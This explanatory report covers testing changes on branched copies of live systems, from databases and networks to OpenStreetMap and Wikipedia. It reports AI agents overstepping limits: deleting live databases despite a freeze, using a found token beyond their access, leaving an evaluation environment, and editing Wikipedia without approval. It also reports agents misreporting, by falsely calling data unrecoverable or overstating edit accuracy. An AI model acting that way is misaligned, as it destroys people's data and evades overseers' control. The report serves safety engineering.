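In the tree search, an agent tries actions on separate branches, then creates more branches from the most promising ones. The simulation creates up to 1,000 branches at once.

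The two databases failed for different reasons. Neon records all edits in a log, and a new branch marks the point where its history splits from its parent's. Each active branch gets its own computing resources, which keeps queries fast but makes Neon 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches and up to 1,500 times slower at switching between them. Neon's cloud service allowed only 20 active branches at a time, so most of the workloads soon reached the limit.

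Dolt stores its data as a tree of blocks and identifies each block by a hash of its contents. A branch is a pointer to the top of a tree, so creating one is almost instant. But queries must follow the tree down to the data, which takes longer as branches and edits accumulate. Dolt's reads were up to 4,000 times slower than Neon's.

A gate that tests one branch per change needs much less than a tree search does, and Dolt completed workloads of that size. Neon's limit would prevent even the queue of 40 changes from all running at once. Dolt can list the differences between two branches and merge them, but Neon had no built-in way to do either, so the operator would need other tools.

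BranchBench runs one agent's task on a database with no other users, so it measures the overhead of making and using copies, but not of reconciling them with other people's changes. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* lists reconciliation as an open research problem, since many copies may eventually have to be reconciled with one another as well as with the original.

### Messages, payments and equipment

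A branch of a database may not include everything a change depends on. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that explores a database from a running Python program, which keeps a description of the tables in memory. If the agent branches only the database and then changes the tables, the program continues to use the old description. If the agent branches only the program, its experimental edits go to the original database. The copy must therefore include both the program and the database.

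Other parts of the live world can't be branched at all. A copied email system can hold a draft and check the recipients, but nobody can make a recipient forget the real message after reading it. A copied accounts database can record a payment, but no money moves, and the bank may refuse the real transaction. A copy of a power grid contains only models of its transformers. Many online services exist only as a single live system controlled by another company. Ang and colleagues suggest that such companies offer versions of their services that can be branched. Until they do, a trial has to use recorded responses or a model that predicts them.

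Agent systems therefore delay actions they can't reverse. TomasuLLM never sends anything over the network early, and CoAgent holds back emails and payments until every agent earlier in its order has finished. An operator can apply the same rule to a change with several steps by putting the irreversible step last and comparing versions just before it. In Khan's travel example, the agent would read the trip date again just before paying for the flight. The traveller could still change the date a minute later, and the agent would then have to ask the airline for a refund.

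## Operating records and failures

Live systems contain things that experiments tend to leave out, such as forgotten passwords, old settings and hardware the test lab lacked. Incident reports are therefore good evidence of how changes can fail. They can't show how often changes fail, because companies rarely write about changes that worked, harmful changes that their checks blocked, or small failures that no customer noticed.

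The available counts have the same gap. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that recorded 18 major outages at four large cloud and network companies between January and 10 November 2026. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of changes the companies made. Cloudflare, one of the four, started more than 50 releases of a single system in one week, or about 2,600 a year at that rate. Many outages are also unrelated to changes. The tracker attributes two of its three Azure outages to power or cooling problems.

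Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage. Even if its list is accurate, the number of cases could rise while agents became safer, because more people were using them.

An individual record can also be out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, mentions significant data loss, but the company that hosted the database has since recovered all the data. Accounts from the organisations involved usually contain more detail, though each organisation has an interest in who is blamed.

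### Agents that worked on the live system

In July 2025, an AI agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Replit's service lets people build software by describing what they want. SaaStr had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran the destructive commands after some of its database queries returned nothing. It then wrongly claimed that the data was unrecoverable, but SaaStr got its records back. According to heise online, in *Artificial intelligence*, the data was real but belonged to a demonstration app, and the incident led to the loss of about 100 hours of work.

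Replit used one database for previews, tests and the live app, and SaaStr had not realized this. Every experiment therefore changed the live database, and the data was protected only if the agent followed instructions.

Replit now gives each app two databases, as it explains in *Development and production databases*. The agent can edit the development database but can only read the live one. Some of the agent's mistakes can still reach the live database, because Replit applies the agent's structural edits, such as a deleted column, when the user publishes the app. Replit therefore flags edits that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

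Before approving an agent's edits, the user can try the app on a temporary copy of the live database with the edits applied. This is a better test than using the development database, which typically holds a few invented records. For example, a rule that no two customers may share an email address works with five invented customers but fails on a real customer list that contains duplicate addresses.

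In February 2026, the AI agent Claude Code destroyed the live course platform of DataTalks.Club, even though its tools included a simple form of trial. It was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud equipment. Terraform keeps a "state file" that lists the equipment it manages, which serves as the snapshot. It can also print a plan of what it would create or destroy, which serves as the list of differences.

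In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the platform's owner, who writes as alexeyondata, describes how the state file was wrong twice. First it was missing because the owner had changed computers, so Terraform had no record of the existing equipment and began to build duplicates. The owner noticed the long list of new equipment, stopped the process and told the agent to delete the duplicates. The owner then gave the agent the old state file for comparison. Without the owner noticing, the agent replaced the current file with the old one and ran Terraform's "destroy" command. The old file listed the live platform, so the command deleted the platform.

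A person who compared the planned deletions with the intended ones would have seen that the plan included the live database, but the owner had let the agent run the commands itself. The owner had also put a new website and the course platform under the same Terraform setup, against Claude's advice, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The owner now runs every destructive command by hand.

### Keeping the copy away from the live world

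In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, was working in a separate test environment when one of its credentials didn't match. According to The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation* (2026), the agent found another access token elsewhere and used it to delete the company's live database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) describes how an error that should have stayed in the test environment reached live storage.

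Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offers tokens restricted to a single project or environment, but its setup process did not make the choice obvious. Making the test environment more faithful would not have helped, because the agent's command never ran in it.

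An operator can close such paths by separating the copy's credentials, addresses and outgoing connections from those of the live system. Credentials are easy to overlook because an exact copy of a server includes its configuration files, which may contain live passwords. Whoever makes the copy has to replace these with passwords that work only in the copy.

Database addresses cause a similar problem. Programs on Replit find their database through a setting called DATABASE_URL. Its value differs between the test and live environments, but its name doesn't, so a program can move from testing to live use without an edit. Under Replit's older system, however, duplicating an app also duplicated that value, so the original and the duplicate wrote to the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026, almost eleven months after the SaaStr incident.

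Restricting outgoing connections protects the live system when the other two measures fail. The PocketOS agent sent its command over the internet to Railway's public interface. If the agent's machine had allowed connections only to a list of test services, the command would have failed even with a valid token.

The copy still needs data from the live system, but that data can flow one way. Replit's agent reads live data from a read-only duplicate, and Project Bluebird planned a one-way feed for its shadow trial of air traffic agents.

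Instructions to the agent can't replace these barriers. SaaStr's agent ignored repeated orders, and PocketOS founder Jer Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", as The Indian Express reported. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents left an evaluation environment in July 2026.

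People's access also needs limits, because agents often work with the permissions of the person using them. A service at Amazon's cloud division failed briefly in December 2025, and the Financial Times blamed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* (2026), the newspaper reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment". Amazon rejects this and blames misconfigured access controls, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Both explanations could be true, because an agent's bad decision can do damage only if the agent has permission to carry it out. Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

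A release system can also send a test update to the live environment by mistake. In September 2020, Microsoft released an update meant for an internal test group, but a fault in the release system sent it straight to live servers, where it crashed the sign-in service. For about three hours, only 17% of sign-in attempts in the Americas succeeded, according to Microsoft's analysis in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis* (2020).

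### A faulty check at Facebook

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 began with routine maintenance. An engineer issued a command to measure the capacity of the backbone, the network that joins the company's data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone instead. Facebook's tool for checking such commands should have stopped this one, but Facebook (2021) found that a bug in the tool let it through.

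A safeguard then spread the failure to Facebook's name servers, which translate web names into addresses. These servers withdraw their own routes if they can't reach the data centres, because losing contact normally indicates a local fault. This time none of them could reach the data centres, so they all withdrew their routes at once. The name servers were still working, but nobody on the internet could find them.

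A gate is software and needs its own tests. On an isolated copy, an operator can give it commands known to be harmful and confirm that it blocks every one. The operator should repeat these tests after each update to the gate, because a gate that has stopped checking looks the same in daily use as one that has found nothing wrong. Facebook also ran regular "storm" drills, in which engineers took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. They had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone, but experience from the drills helped them restart the services without overloading them.

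### A combination that the test laboratory lacked

On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world. Some British police forces could not receive online crime reports. The cause was a change that Microsoft had begun installing in July on its gateways, the servers that receive users' requests and pass them on. Microsoft traced the failure to a defect that made tasks on a server wait for one another under certain loads, according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026). The defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

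Microsoft had tested the change under load, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores and with a different mix of traffic. The conditions that triggered the defect therefore did not occur in the laboratory, or in the live system for more than three months. Then, about 15 hours before the outage, Teams traffic moved to these gateways from a separate system. Nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. At the daily peak in the United States, servers began to fail, and their traffic moved to the remaining ones, which then failed as well. More than 80% stopped responding in under two hours, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

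Microsoft considers transferring Teams traffic a normal operation, and the missing capacity would have been harmless on its own. A laboratory test could have combined the two on the newest hardware, but only if someone had thought to do so.

El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause. The case is still relevant to AI agents, because the change would also have passed the laboratory's tests if an agent had written it.

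### Forward's claim to prevent all configuration outages

The company Forward sells a digital twin for computer networks and claims that it can prevent every outage caused by a configuration error. In TechRadar's *Every other industry running mission critical infrastructure solved this problem years ago*, co-founder Nikhil Handigol said that this "100%" claim had no conditions, but he also described what it depends on.

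Forward's software collects the configuration and current state of every device and builds a model from them. It uses header space analysis, which follows whole sets of packets through a network, to work out what a proposed change would do. Forward compares the model with real test hardware from each manufacturer it supports. Customers can take a new snapshot just before a change. Handigol acknowledges that a proof can't be more reliable than its inputs.

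The "100%" claim covers only configuration errors, so it excludes power failures, broken cables and defects such as the one in Microsoft's gateways. Handigol also says that the product currently proves how changes affect connectivity and security, and that broader analysis is still to come. A change could therefore pass if it keeps every destination reachable but overloads a link, which is a common cause of failed changes at Alibaba.

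Even within this scope, the model may misinterpret a manufacturer's command, as Batfish did. Tests on real hardware reduce this risk, but Forward could eliminate it only by testing every feature and combination of features that its customers use.

The published evidence consists of examples. In Help Net Security's *Forward launches Predict to test network changes before deployment*, an engineer at the trading company IG Group describes deliberately testing changes that would have taken the network down, and reports that the software caught them. These are useful tests of the software, but the engineer doesn't say how many there were. The engineer also already knew that these changes would cause severe faults, whereas operators most need help with faults that nobody expects.

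Tech Field Day presents a more detailed demonstration, a replay of an AI agent's 240-step migration of an internal web service from San Jose to Atlanta. The agent wrote its tests before its commands. Its first proposal failed because a route announcement didn't reach the core of the network. After the agent corrected this, a comparison with the old network showed that the new version would expose internal servers to the internet, so the agent added a firewall rule to block the access. The replay shows that the feedback can help an agent find and repair two kinds of mistake, but a single replay can't show how often a harmful change would pass.

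Neither Handigol's interview nor the launch announcement gives a rate of false passes or the number of changes tested. Alibaba has published figures on how often its verifier's predictions matched real routers.

Forward is in a good position to measure such a rate. In the demonstration, its software takes a new snapshot after each change and compares the result with the prediction. The company could publish how many changes passed, how many of those behaved differently from the prediction, and how many caused an outage. If 3,000 independent changes passed and none caused an outage, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 0.1% on the outage rate among passed changes.

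The new snapshot contains the routing tables that the real devices computed, so it can reveal a wrong prediction of those tables. But if the same model then works out where packets go, a mistake in its forwarding rules affects both sides of the comparison and could go undetected. Measurements of real traffic would provide an independent check.

### Releasing a change in stages

After a trial, the operator can release the change in stages, starting with a small part of the live world. The operator compares the results there with those predicted from the copy, then extends the change to a larger part if they match, or stops and undoes it if they don't. Xia's grid gate worked similarly when it granted only part of a request at first.

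Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many other companies' websites, adopted this method for configuration changes after two outages in late 2025. The company already released software gradually, but its *Code Orange* (2025) explains that it sent configuration changes to data centres in hundreds of cities at once. One such change disrupted traffic for more than two hours in November, and another affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes in December.

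Cloudflare now bundles a configuration change into a package and releases it in waves. Software monitors the network's health during each wave and automatically reverses the change if it detects a problem. For one system, the first wave goes to customers who don't pay. According to Cloudflare, a faulty change to this system would now affect only a small percentage of those customers before the software reversed it. This limits the total harm but exposes non-paying customers to the most risk.

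The number of people or requests in the first stage limits how small a problem the operator can detect. Suppose one request in 1,000 normally fails and the changed part handles 1,000 requests a minute. In ten minutes the operator expects 10 failures, give or take about 3 by chance. If the change doubles the failure rate, there will be about 20, which is hard to explain by chance. If it raises the rate by only 10%, there will be about 11, which is within the normal variation. To detect this smaller rise as clearly, the operator would have to run the test until about 900 failures were expected, when the change would add about 90 and the chance variation would be about 30. At the same rate of requests, that takes 15 hours.

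The unchanged part of the network is a useful comparison during this time. If failures rise in both parts, the cause is probably something else, such as a surge in traffic.

A staged release can detect errors in the copy, including any that the checks share. The first stage uses the real hardware, line limits and people, who may object to the change or respond in ways that nobody modelled. In the three-node example, it would expose the hot power line if it put enough power through the line and someone measured the temperature.

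However, the first stage tests a change only under the conditions that occur during that stage. Microsoft released its gateway change in stages over several weeks without any sign of trouble, because the surge and the missing capacity did not coincide until November. In a copy, testers can create a rare condition on purpose and repeat it without harming anyone.

Releasing a change in stages also creates mixtures of old and new settings that the final state won't contain. In the second Swisscom outage, adding one router with the wrong routes was enough to lose half of some traffic. An operator who plans to release a change in five waves should therefore use the copy to test the state after each wave, including the last.

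### A cleanup program that deleted too much

Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026 shows how much the speed of a change matters. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to other networks. Staff had been removing unwanted blocks by hand, and Cloudflare wrote a program to do this as part of its effort to make changes safer.

The program was supposed to ask a database for the blocks awaiting deletion, but it sent the filter "pending_delete" without a value. The database treated the empty value as no filter and returned every block. The program then began to delete them all, along with their settings.

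In *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain why testing missed this. The staging environment resembled the live one as closely as possible, but its imitation data was not good enough to reveal the fault. The engineers had successfully tested the steps a customer would take to remove a block, but not what happened when the new program made changes without a customer's request.

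The program withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that pace, about 22 a minute, it would have withdrawn all of them in just over three and a quarter hours. If Cloudflare had applied the change to every block at once, no one could have stopped it partway. But no check compared the first withdrawals with a prediction, so this was a slow change rather than a proper staged release. An automatic limit of 50 withdrawals would have stopped the program in under two and a half minutes. Cloudflare plans a similar safeguard that would halt unusually fast or broad changes.

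Many of those affected had no part in the change. Laravel, a Cloudflare customer, hosts other companies' applications. Its service was unreachable for about three and a quarter hours, although its own servers stayed healthy (Laravel, 2026).

### Undoing a change

A staged release is only as safe as the operator's ability to reverse the first stage. In several of these incidents, the failure also damaged the means of recovery:

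| Incident | Obstacle to recovery |
|---|---|
| Microsoft sign-in service, 2020 | The faulty release system had corrupted the records it needed to reverse the update |
| Facebook, 2021 | Remote access and many repair tools depended on the failed network, so engineers had to go to the data centres |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | For about 300 address blocks, the program had also deleted settings that customers couldn't restore themselves |
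| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | The command had deleted the visible backups along with the database |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | The faulty change was months old, and waiting traffic overloaded servers as soon as they restarted |

Operators can find some of these obstacles by rehearsing the reversal on the copy. They can apply the change, undo it, and compare the result with the original snapshot. A rehearsal on realistic data would probably have shown that Cloudflare's program removed settings as well as routes. It would not have shown that the tools for undoing a live change depended on the live network, because the copy and its tools would still have been working.

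A common way to undo a bad configuration is to restore the last version that worked. During an eight-hour Azure outage, Microsoft first blocked all further changes, then installed its "last known good" configuration in phases, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. This method works well for settings, which an operator can replace as a whole. It works less well for a database that many people edit, because it also removes everything they have added since that version was saved, as happens when a region is restored in Minecraft.

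Deletions can be permanent if no backup survives. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, which then could not air. A rollback also cannot undo sent messages or physical damage. A small first stage reduces the number of people they affect but does not make them reversible.

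A delay can make some deletions reversible. Abdelwahab reports that Railway already kept storage for 48 hours when it was deleted through the website, but the interface that the PocketOS agent used deleted it at once. Deletions through either route now take effect after 48 hours. The delay protects data only if someone notices the deletion in time and the agent can't cancel the delay.

Backups also need testing. Every night, alexeyondata, the owner of the DataTalks.Club platform, now builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. This takes 20 to 30 minutes. The query confirms that the backup opens and contains data, but not that every record is intact. He keeps the restored database until the next one is ready, in case the live one fails. It could also serve as a fresh working copy for testing the next change.

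## Shared maps and encyclopedias: what checks cannot decide

A shared map or encyclopedia has to match something outside it, such as the streets of a town. It also belongs to volunteers who have views on what it should contain. Testing an edit in a copy can't directly show whether the edit is accurate or whether the volunteers consent to it.

OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-edited world map, is a database of nodes, ways and tags. A node is a point with a latitude and longitude. A way is an ordered list of nodes, which can represent a road or the outline of a building. Tags describe what a node or way represents. For example, a residential street has the tag "highway=residential".

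### Preparing an automated edit

The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Sandbox for editing* describes a development server where people can first try out programs they write to edit the map. The server usually runs the same code as the live site, but it has separate accounts and a nearly empty database. It doesn't draw a map by default, so testers who want to see the result must extract the data and draw it themselves.

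Zverev, a developer who often tests map editors, notes that they tend to break on complex data, so a program that works on a few invented streets may fail in a real city. In *OpenStreetMap To Sandbox*, Zverev provides a script that copies a real area. The tester draws a box on a map, gives the script the four coordinates and logs in to the development server. The script first deletes the data already in the sandbox, then uploads the copy. The instructions include a warning never to change the server addresses.

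Every object on the map has an ID number, and its copy in the sandbox gets a new one. A list of edits made in the sandbox therefore can't be applied directly to the live map. The operator has to translate the ID numbers or run the program again on live data. If the operator runs it again, the trial has tested the program but not the exact edits that go live, so the operator should compare the new list of edits with the one from the sandbox.

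Several checks can run before the upload. JOSM, a map editor, detects roads that cross at the same level without sharing a node, which a route planner would treat as unconnected. The OpenStreetMap Wiki also lists checks for lines that cross themselves, outlines that don't close, and roads that end within a few metres of another road without joining it. A program can compare tags with a list of known values, although OpenStreetMap lets mappers invent new ones. It can also calculate routes between the same places on the old and new maps and list the differences, much as a network verifier does for packets.

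### A road that passes every check

Suppose a map shows a short street, Orchard Close, ending four metres from Mill Lane. The check for unjoined roads returns a warning. An agent looks at an aerial photograph, but trees hide the spot. The agent extends Orchard Close to a new node on Mill Lane, then tests the edit with 500 routes on a copy of the town's map.

| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
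| Lines and outlines are valid | pass | pass |
| No road ends just short of another | one warning | pass |
| All tags have known values | pass | pass |
| All 500 test routes exist | pass | pass: 12 are shorter, none longer |

One of the 12 routes runs from the last house in Orchard Close to a shop on Mill Lane. Before the edit, it went round by the main road and was 1,400 metres long. Now it is 150 metres. By every measure in the table, the map is at least as good as it was before.

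But a brick wall stands between the two streets. A delivery driver who follows the new route will have to turn back.

The checks would return the same results if there were no wall and an earlier mapper had forgotten to join the roads. Testing more routes wouldn't help, nor would a better copy, because the copy already matches the live map. The agent needs evidence from the ground, such as a recent street photograph or a report from someone who lives nearby. The wiki's advice for this warning is to connect the roads "if required", which leaves the decision to the mapper. Barnes, a member of the volunteer Data Working Group, which handles disputes and damage to the map, stated the principle in a July 2026 notice: "we map what is verifiable on the ground".

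The same problem affects a gate for building outlines that Niroshan and Carswell tested in Dublin in *Addressing GeoAI Governance* (2026). AI programs can draw building outlines from aerial images, but some outlines have ragged edges or merge neighbouring houses. The gate scores each outline's shape using measures that include perimeter, elongation and compactness. Each building type has its own limit, set so that 95% of the city's existing OpenStreetMap outlines of that type score below it. The gate accepts outlines that score below the limit, sends those that score up to 1.5 times the limit to a person, and rejects the rest.

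The gate accepted 93.6% of 16,118 AI-drawn outlines, sent 4.8% for review and rejected 1.6%. Niroshan and Carswell estimate that this would reduce the reviewers' work from 134 hours to about 6.5. They examined 50 rejected outlines by hand and found that three were real buildings with unusual shapes. They don't report a similar check of the roughly 15,000 accepted outlines, so the share that was wrongly accepted is unknown.

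The gate doesn't compare an outline with a survey or a photograph, so a neat rectangle would pass even if the building had been demolished. Niroshan and Carswell leave detecting plausible but false shapes to future work. An operator could estimate the share of accepted outlines that are false by checking a random sample on the ground. If all 300 outlines in a sample were correct, the rule of three would put that share below 1%, which still allows about 150 false buildings.

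### The code of conduct for automated edits

OpenStreetMap requires more than a technical trial for automated edits. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Automated Edits code of conduct* covers edits that change objects without a person reviewing each one, including those made by bots, bulk imports and people using find-and-replace.

Before the edit, the operator publishes a page with a name and contact details, the reason for the edit, the schedule, and a detailed description of how the program chooses and changes objects. The page also links to any consultation and explains how to opt out. The operator must then discuss the plan where the affected mappers will see it, such as on a national forum if the edit concerns one country. Any later extension needs a new discussion. The few exceptions include fixing obvious typos, vandalism and the operator's own earlier mistakes.

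The program should start with a few edits and use only current data, so that it doesn't overwrite newer work. The operator keeps what is needed to undo the edits, groups them into small regions so that local mappers can follow them, and labels them as automated. If a mapper asks the operator to stop changing objects the mapper has edited, the operator must alter the program to skip them.

Following all these rules doesn't guarantee acceptance. Other mappers may still dislike the result, and the community may revert it.

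The rules exist partly because an automated edit can alter the work of many people in places and cultures the operator doesn't know. The code of conduct gives the example of replacing "surface=chipseal" with "surface=asphalt". Chipseal is a cheaper road surface made of stone chips pressed into a sticky layer. The replacement would pass a check for known tags, but it would erase a distinction that somebody may have recorded in person. Even an apparent typo can be ambiguous. The tag "playground=swingy" looks like a misspelling of "swing", but the mapper may have meant "springy", a toy mounted on a spring.

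Another reason is that OpenStreetMap works by consensus, not majority vote. If only a few people object, the operator is expected to find out why and, if they can't agree, to consider leaving out those people's edits or their area. People have to negotiate such an agreement, but once the operator has promised to leave a town alone, a program can enforce the promise by checking that no object in the town changes.

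Automated edits are also hard to revert once other people have edited the same objects. A large reversal can affect people who had nothing to do with the edit. In June 2026, removing a faulty mass import delayed data updates for several services, according to weeklyOSM (2026), a community newsletter.

These rules delay additions to the map. Niroshan and Carswell point out that AI programs can produce millions of outlines a day, while volunteers can review only a few thousand. Where there are few mappers, a long delay may keep real buildings off the map. But discussing a plan once takes much less time than reviewing every outline, and it can reveal a problem that affects all of them.

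### How the rules apply to AI-assisted mapping

*Map Features in OpenStreetMap with Computer Vision* describes a tool that the company Mozilla.ai released in March 2025 to find swimming pools in aerial images. The tool removed duplicates, showed each new pool to a person, and uploaded the approved ones directly to the live map. Its developer could map two or three pools a minute by hand and 10 to 15 with the tool, which left four to six seconds to check each one.

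Many of the outlines were badly drawn, and nobody had discussed the import with local mappers. Members of the Data Working Group reverted most of the problematic pools. One of them, Andy, described the work in a forum thread, *About mapping features with computer vision*. He tried to leave the accounts' ordinary edits alone but accidentally reverted some. The developer acknowledged in the same thread that the community should have been consulted first. weeklyOSM reported that Mozilla.ai disabled the public demonstration, removed the upload function and promised to erase the edits.

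Andy also pointed out that aerial images are sometimes shifted from the true position. A program that relies on one source copies the shift, however well it draws, while a person can compare several sources. Andy could still recognize service roads that Amazon had added nearby years earlier, partly because they were out of position.

In another forum thread, *Editors adding buildings through AI tools?*, one mapper thought that most or all complaints were about poor work, regardless of how the program had detected the buildings. A bot operator in the thread deliberately starts every run by hand and checks the edits afterwards. If the bot ran automatically and its operator were in hospital, it could keep making mistakes until someone banned the account.

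Moderators also enforce the duty to communicate. In May 2025, Graeme Fitzpatrick of the Data Working Group blocked an account called DeepScanBot until its operator followed the import procedures, named the data source and answered other mappers' comments. In July 2026, Fitzpatrick blocked another user, even though that user had created the required page and a forum post. *OSM_PGM_TR blocked by Fizzie-DWG*, the block notice, explains that "walls of AI text" did not count as communicating with other mappers. Moderators may also delete AI-written posts from the forum, according to *Reminder of AI and chatbot policy on the forum*. So an agent can help its operator plan an edit, but it can't consult other mappers on the operator's behalf.

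Generative AI was still causing disputes in November 2026, when the French community began drafting rules for its forum. weeklyOSM (2026) lists wrong map contributions among the problems that led to the draft.

Requiring a person to approve each object may help less than it seems. *AI-assisted mapping*, by the Heidelberg geoinformation institute HeiGIT, describes an experiment in which 37 student mappers in Ghana corrected AI-drawn roads in regions they knew. Some unknowingly received the same area as others so that the researchers could compare their edits. The researchers designed the experiment because they don't know how often people improve AI-drawn roads, make them worse or approve them out of trust.

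Mistakes that people approve may also remain on the map for a long time. Heidelberg University's *AI-Generated Buildings in OpenStreetMap* reports that mappers modify AI-generated buildings less often than other buildings. The researchers see this as a sign that nobody keeps them up to date, though it could also mean that they need fewer corrections. AI-made objects are also difficult to find later. In HeiGIT's *New Paper "Transparency and Trust in Collaborative Mapping"*, programs that distinguished AI-drawn roads from human ones became less accurate on real edits that mixed the two. This is a good reason to label automated edits when they go live.

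### AI-written code for OpenStreetMap's website

In April 2026, the volunteers who maintain the software for OpenStreetMap's website discussed low-effort contributions written by AI. These were proposed changes to code, not to map data. The project runs automatic tests on each proposal before a maintainer reviews it.

In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, Norman (2026) had planned to suggest stricter treatment of proposals that failed these tests, but found after reviewing the data that most AI-written proposals passed. Stricter treatment of failures would therefore not be enough. Norman gave no percentage and did not report how many of the passing proposals had faults. The finding shows that the tests would not save the maintainers much work, but it doesn't measure how often the tests let bad code through. It also provides no evidence about how often AI-made map edits are correct.

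Another maintainer, Hughes, described what happens during review when a contributor just passes the comments to a language model. The model treats every comment, even a question, as an order and doesn't suggest that the original solution might be better. It makes the requested correction but may leave behind code that is no longer needed, and each round of corrections breaks something else. Maintainers normally accept the work of reviewing a beginner's code because the beginner learns from it. If the contributor doesn't learn, the next proposal takes just as much effort to review. Hughes was willing to work with people who used a language model as a tool, as long as they reviewed its output themselves.

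### Wikipedia's bot trials and TomWikiAssist

Wikipedia tests bots partly on the live encyclopedia. On the English-language edition, an operator files a public request that describes the bot's task and how it works. Volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group discuss the request and can allow a trial limited to a set number of edits, often about 50, or days. After the trial, the bot stops while people inspect its edits. The group can approve the task, reject it, or ask for corrections and another trial.

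If reviewers find no fault in 50 edits, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on the fault rate, as long as later edits are of the same kind. This bound is useful for a bot with one narrow task, such as repairing a certain type of link. It is less informative about an agent that chooses its own subjects, because 50 good edits on one subject are weak evidence about edits on the next.

In early March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting without applying for approval. According to The Wikipedian's blog post *TomWikiAssist*, the agent ran on Claude and used OpenClaw, a program that lets a model act without step-by-step instructions. On 6 March, volunteers who review new articles recognized the text as AI-generated. When they raised this, the agent said it was an AI, and an administrator blocked it.

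In a blog post, *The Interrogation* (2026), the agent called the block fair because it had edited at scale without approval. But it maintained that its edits "cited verifiable sources" and objected that editors had asked about its identity and hardly mentioned the edits. It also described the edits as "cited and accurate", according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026).

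The agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, called the ban an overreaction. He thought important material was missing from Wikipedia and that the agent "could probably do a decent job of adding it", which is a more modest claim than the agent's. According to the agent's post, Jacobs had not reviewed the edits before they went live. He also said he might have suggested that the agent write about the experience, so the complaints may have been partly his idea.

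IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that the administrator blocked the account because autonomous editing at scale requires prior approval. According to The Wikipedian, Wikipedia already prohibited using AI to generate new articles from scratch. A broader ban on using language models to generate or rewrite article content came later, on 20 March, so it was not the reason for the block. Editors also wanted to know who was responsible for the agent and whether that person had told it to edit.

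The dispute was therefore mainly about permission and responsibility. The Wikipedian thought one of the articles could pass a casual review, though not an expert one. Even if every statement was correct, the agent had bypassed the people who decide whether a bot may edit and who will be responsible for fixing its mistakes. A program can check that a source exists and perhaps that it supports a sentence, but editors have to decide whether the encyclopedia needs the article.

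An approval process also works only if operators use it. Some editors argued that the rules on "bot-like editing" already covered AI agents, while others pointed out that an agent can work at a human pace and avoid attention. On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent that had ignored warnings across a range of articles.

### Simulated people

The people affected by a change are usually absent from the copy. The copy used to test the Minecraft bridge, for example, included the neighbours' fences but not the neighbours. Operators could try using language models to play the missing people, and researchers have begun to measure how realistic such models are.

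Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used a benchmark in which an AI agent helps airline and retail customers. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the same role in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. Their index averages six scores from 0 to 100:

- Four scores compare behaviour: style, the way customers give information, requests for clarification and reactions to errors.
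- One score measures whether the agent succeeds about as often with simulated customers as with real ones.
- One score compares the customers' ratings of the agent.

Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7 on the index, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly where a person would have objected. GPT-5.1 also overrated the service by 18% of the rating scale. These differences made the tasks easier for the agent and made its results look better than they were.

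Newer models may not solve this, because greater general ability did not reliably make a model a better simulator. Special training has had mixed results. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that Naous and colleagues trained models on real users' conversations, and that AI assistants did worse with these more realistic simulated users. But in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour scored only 46.9 to 67.2.

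Simulators also represent some groups worse than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulators with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using the retail tasks from the same benchmark. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulators were least accurate at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An operator who tests a map edit on simulated residents could therefore get the least reliable answers about communities that the models imitate poorly.

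Both studies concern customer service, which is easier to simulate than a community's response. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, each participant played a customer with an assigned task, such as booking a flight from New York to Seattle. People affected by a map edit have their own interests, which nobody has written down, and they may know things that no model has been given.

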